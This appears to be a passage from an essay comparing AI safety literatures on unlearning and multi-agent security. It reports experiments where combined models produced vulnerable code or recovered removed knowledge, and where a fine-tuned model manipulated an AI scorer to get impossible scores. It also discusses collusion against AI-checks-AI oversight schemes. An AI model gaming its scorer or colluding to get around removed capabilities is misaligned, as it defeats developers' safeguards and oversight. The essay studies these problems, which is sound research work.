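Neither group of researchers makes much use of the other's work on this. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, two models together wrote vulnerable code far more often than either did alone. Barez and colleagues don't cite it, although it appeared before their paper. Hammond and colleagues describe it in detail, but their discussions of emergent agency and security don't mention unlearning. The experiment doesn't show whether combining models could also get around unlearning, because the skilled model refused harmful requests but had not lost any knowledge, and overcoming a refusal may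 be easier than replacing missing knowledge.

The gap between the two literatures persists despite contact between their researchers. Ben Bucknall co-wrote both the unlearning paper and the one on multi-agent security. Barez and colleagues cite a study Schroeder de Witt co-wrote on how to unlearn poisoned training data. People who know both subjects still tend to write for one audience at a time.

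Each paper could have used the other's findings. Hammond and colleagues suggest model editing, which changes chosen parts of a trained model, as one possible way to prevent collusion. Barez and colleagues list it as an unlearning method and warn that the right parts to change are hard to find. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could earn trust by committing to erase private information that others reveal to it. This is plausible if the information is only in a conversation or a file, but if the system has also trained on it, nobody could be certain that the system had erased the information.

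Researchers could test the shared problem with a harmless subject such as medieval history. They would make one model unlearn the subject, pair it with a second model that knows only part of it, and ask them questions that require combining facts. Suppose the unlearned model gets 30% right alone and the helper gets 35%. If they get 36% together, the removal still works well, but if they get 60%, it has failed in the way that matters for a network of agents. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test and found that their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the missing facts. In a network, another agent could supply that passage.

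A list can also draw attention to a neglected problem. Many proposals for safe AI rely on one system to check another, but their developers usually think of their work as research on single systems. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether such schemes would withstand collusion. In a small experiment on a related weakness, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and sometimes got a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that the scorers would be human.

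The model had just read about this kind of trick, and it was small even for its time, so the 4% is weak evidence about other models. But the experiment measured a problem that lay between two areas of research, and other researchers can repeat it with better models.

### Evidence from other sciences

Studies of science give some support to both sides. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in larger fields, citations go disproportionately to already well-cited papers, and new papers have less chance of becoming central. One explanation is that researchers can't read everything, so they fall back on well-known work. If so, a smaller field with its own list of problems may give a new idea a better chance of being noticed.

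However, Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes and didn't test what happens when a large one splits. AI safety is also far smaller than the largest fields in their data. Even if their finding applies there, a famous list may have the same effect as a famous paper, by directing newcomers to problems that are already widely cited.

Researchers can miss useful connections when their literatures are separate, as a case from medicine shows. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some researchers had written about the effects of fish oil on blood, while others had described abnormal blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial later supported this for some patients. There may be similar unnoticed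 connections between research on unlearning and research on groups of agents, though one success doesn't show how common they are.

The mathematician David Hilbert presented the best-known list of open problems in 1900. His tenth problem asked for a general procedure to determine whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert stated the problem precisely enough that others could prove no such procedure exists, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. Hilbert's sixth problem, to put physics on a foundation of axioms, is so broad that people still disagree about what would count as solving it.

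The unlearning paper's central claim would also benefit from being stated more precisely. "Unlearning can't control capabilities" is closer to Hilbert's sixth problem, while "no method can remove this ability without lowering scores in general biology by at least 10 points" is closer to his tenth. But Hilbert's list is weak evidence that lists speed up research. People remember it partly because mathematicians solved many of its problems, which they might have done without it. Mathematicians also agree on what a proof is, and their problems don't change, whereas a problem in AI safety may change with the next generation of models.

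### Looking after shared problems

On this evidence, subfield lists have sharpened problems more than they have fragmented them, but mostly when a problem clearly belongs to one subfield. The gap between unlearning and multi-agent research probably became visible only because both groups wrote down what they were working on, but that doesn't help much if nobody reads both lists. The writers are in the best position to make the connection.

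In their table of case studies, Hammond and colleagues already mark each case under every category it fits, so a reader who starts from any of those categories will find it. The experiment on hidden messages appears under both collusion and security, and the one on combining safe models appears under both emergent agency and security. The table could also have included a column for related problems in other subfields, which would have linked the second experiment to unlearning.

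Defining terms is another easy remedy. Hammond and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "conflict" more broadly than other writers, and why. If every list did this for its main terms, fewer readers would mistake one kind of emergence for another. A list could also name a problem it shares with a neighbouring subfield and propose an experiment that people from both could run, such as the one that pairs an unlearned model with a helper.

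Lists also need someone to update them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues number their versions and invite new contributors, so they can record when someone has solved a problem, shown that it was badly posed, or found that another subfield already studies it. People who write field-wide surveys could take on the problems that no subfield has claimed, because they already have to read across subfields. Anwar and colleagues came close to doing this in 2024, when they proposed comparing limits on what an agent knows with limits on what it can observe and do. If they had also included the other agents it can talk to, they would have covered the case in which one model supplies what a developer removed from another.
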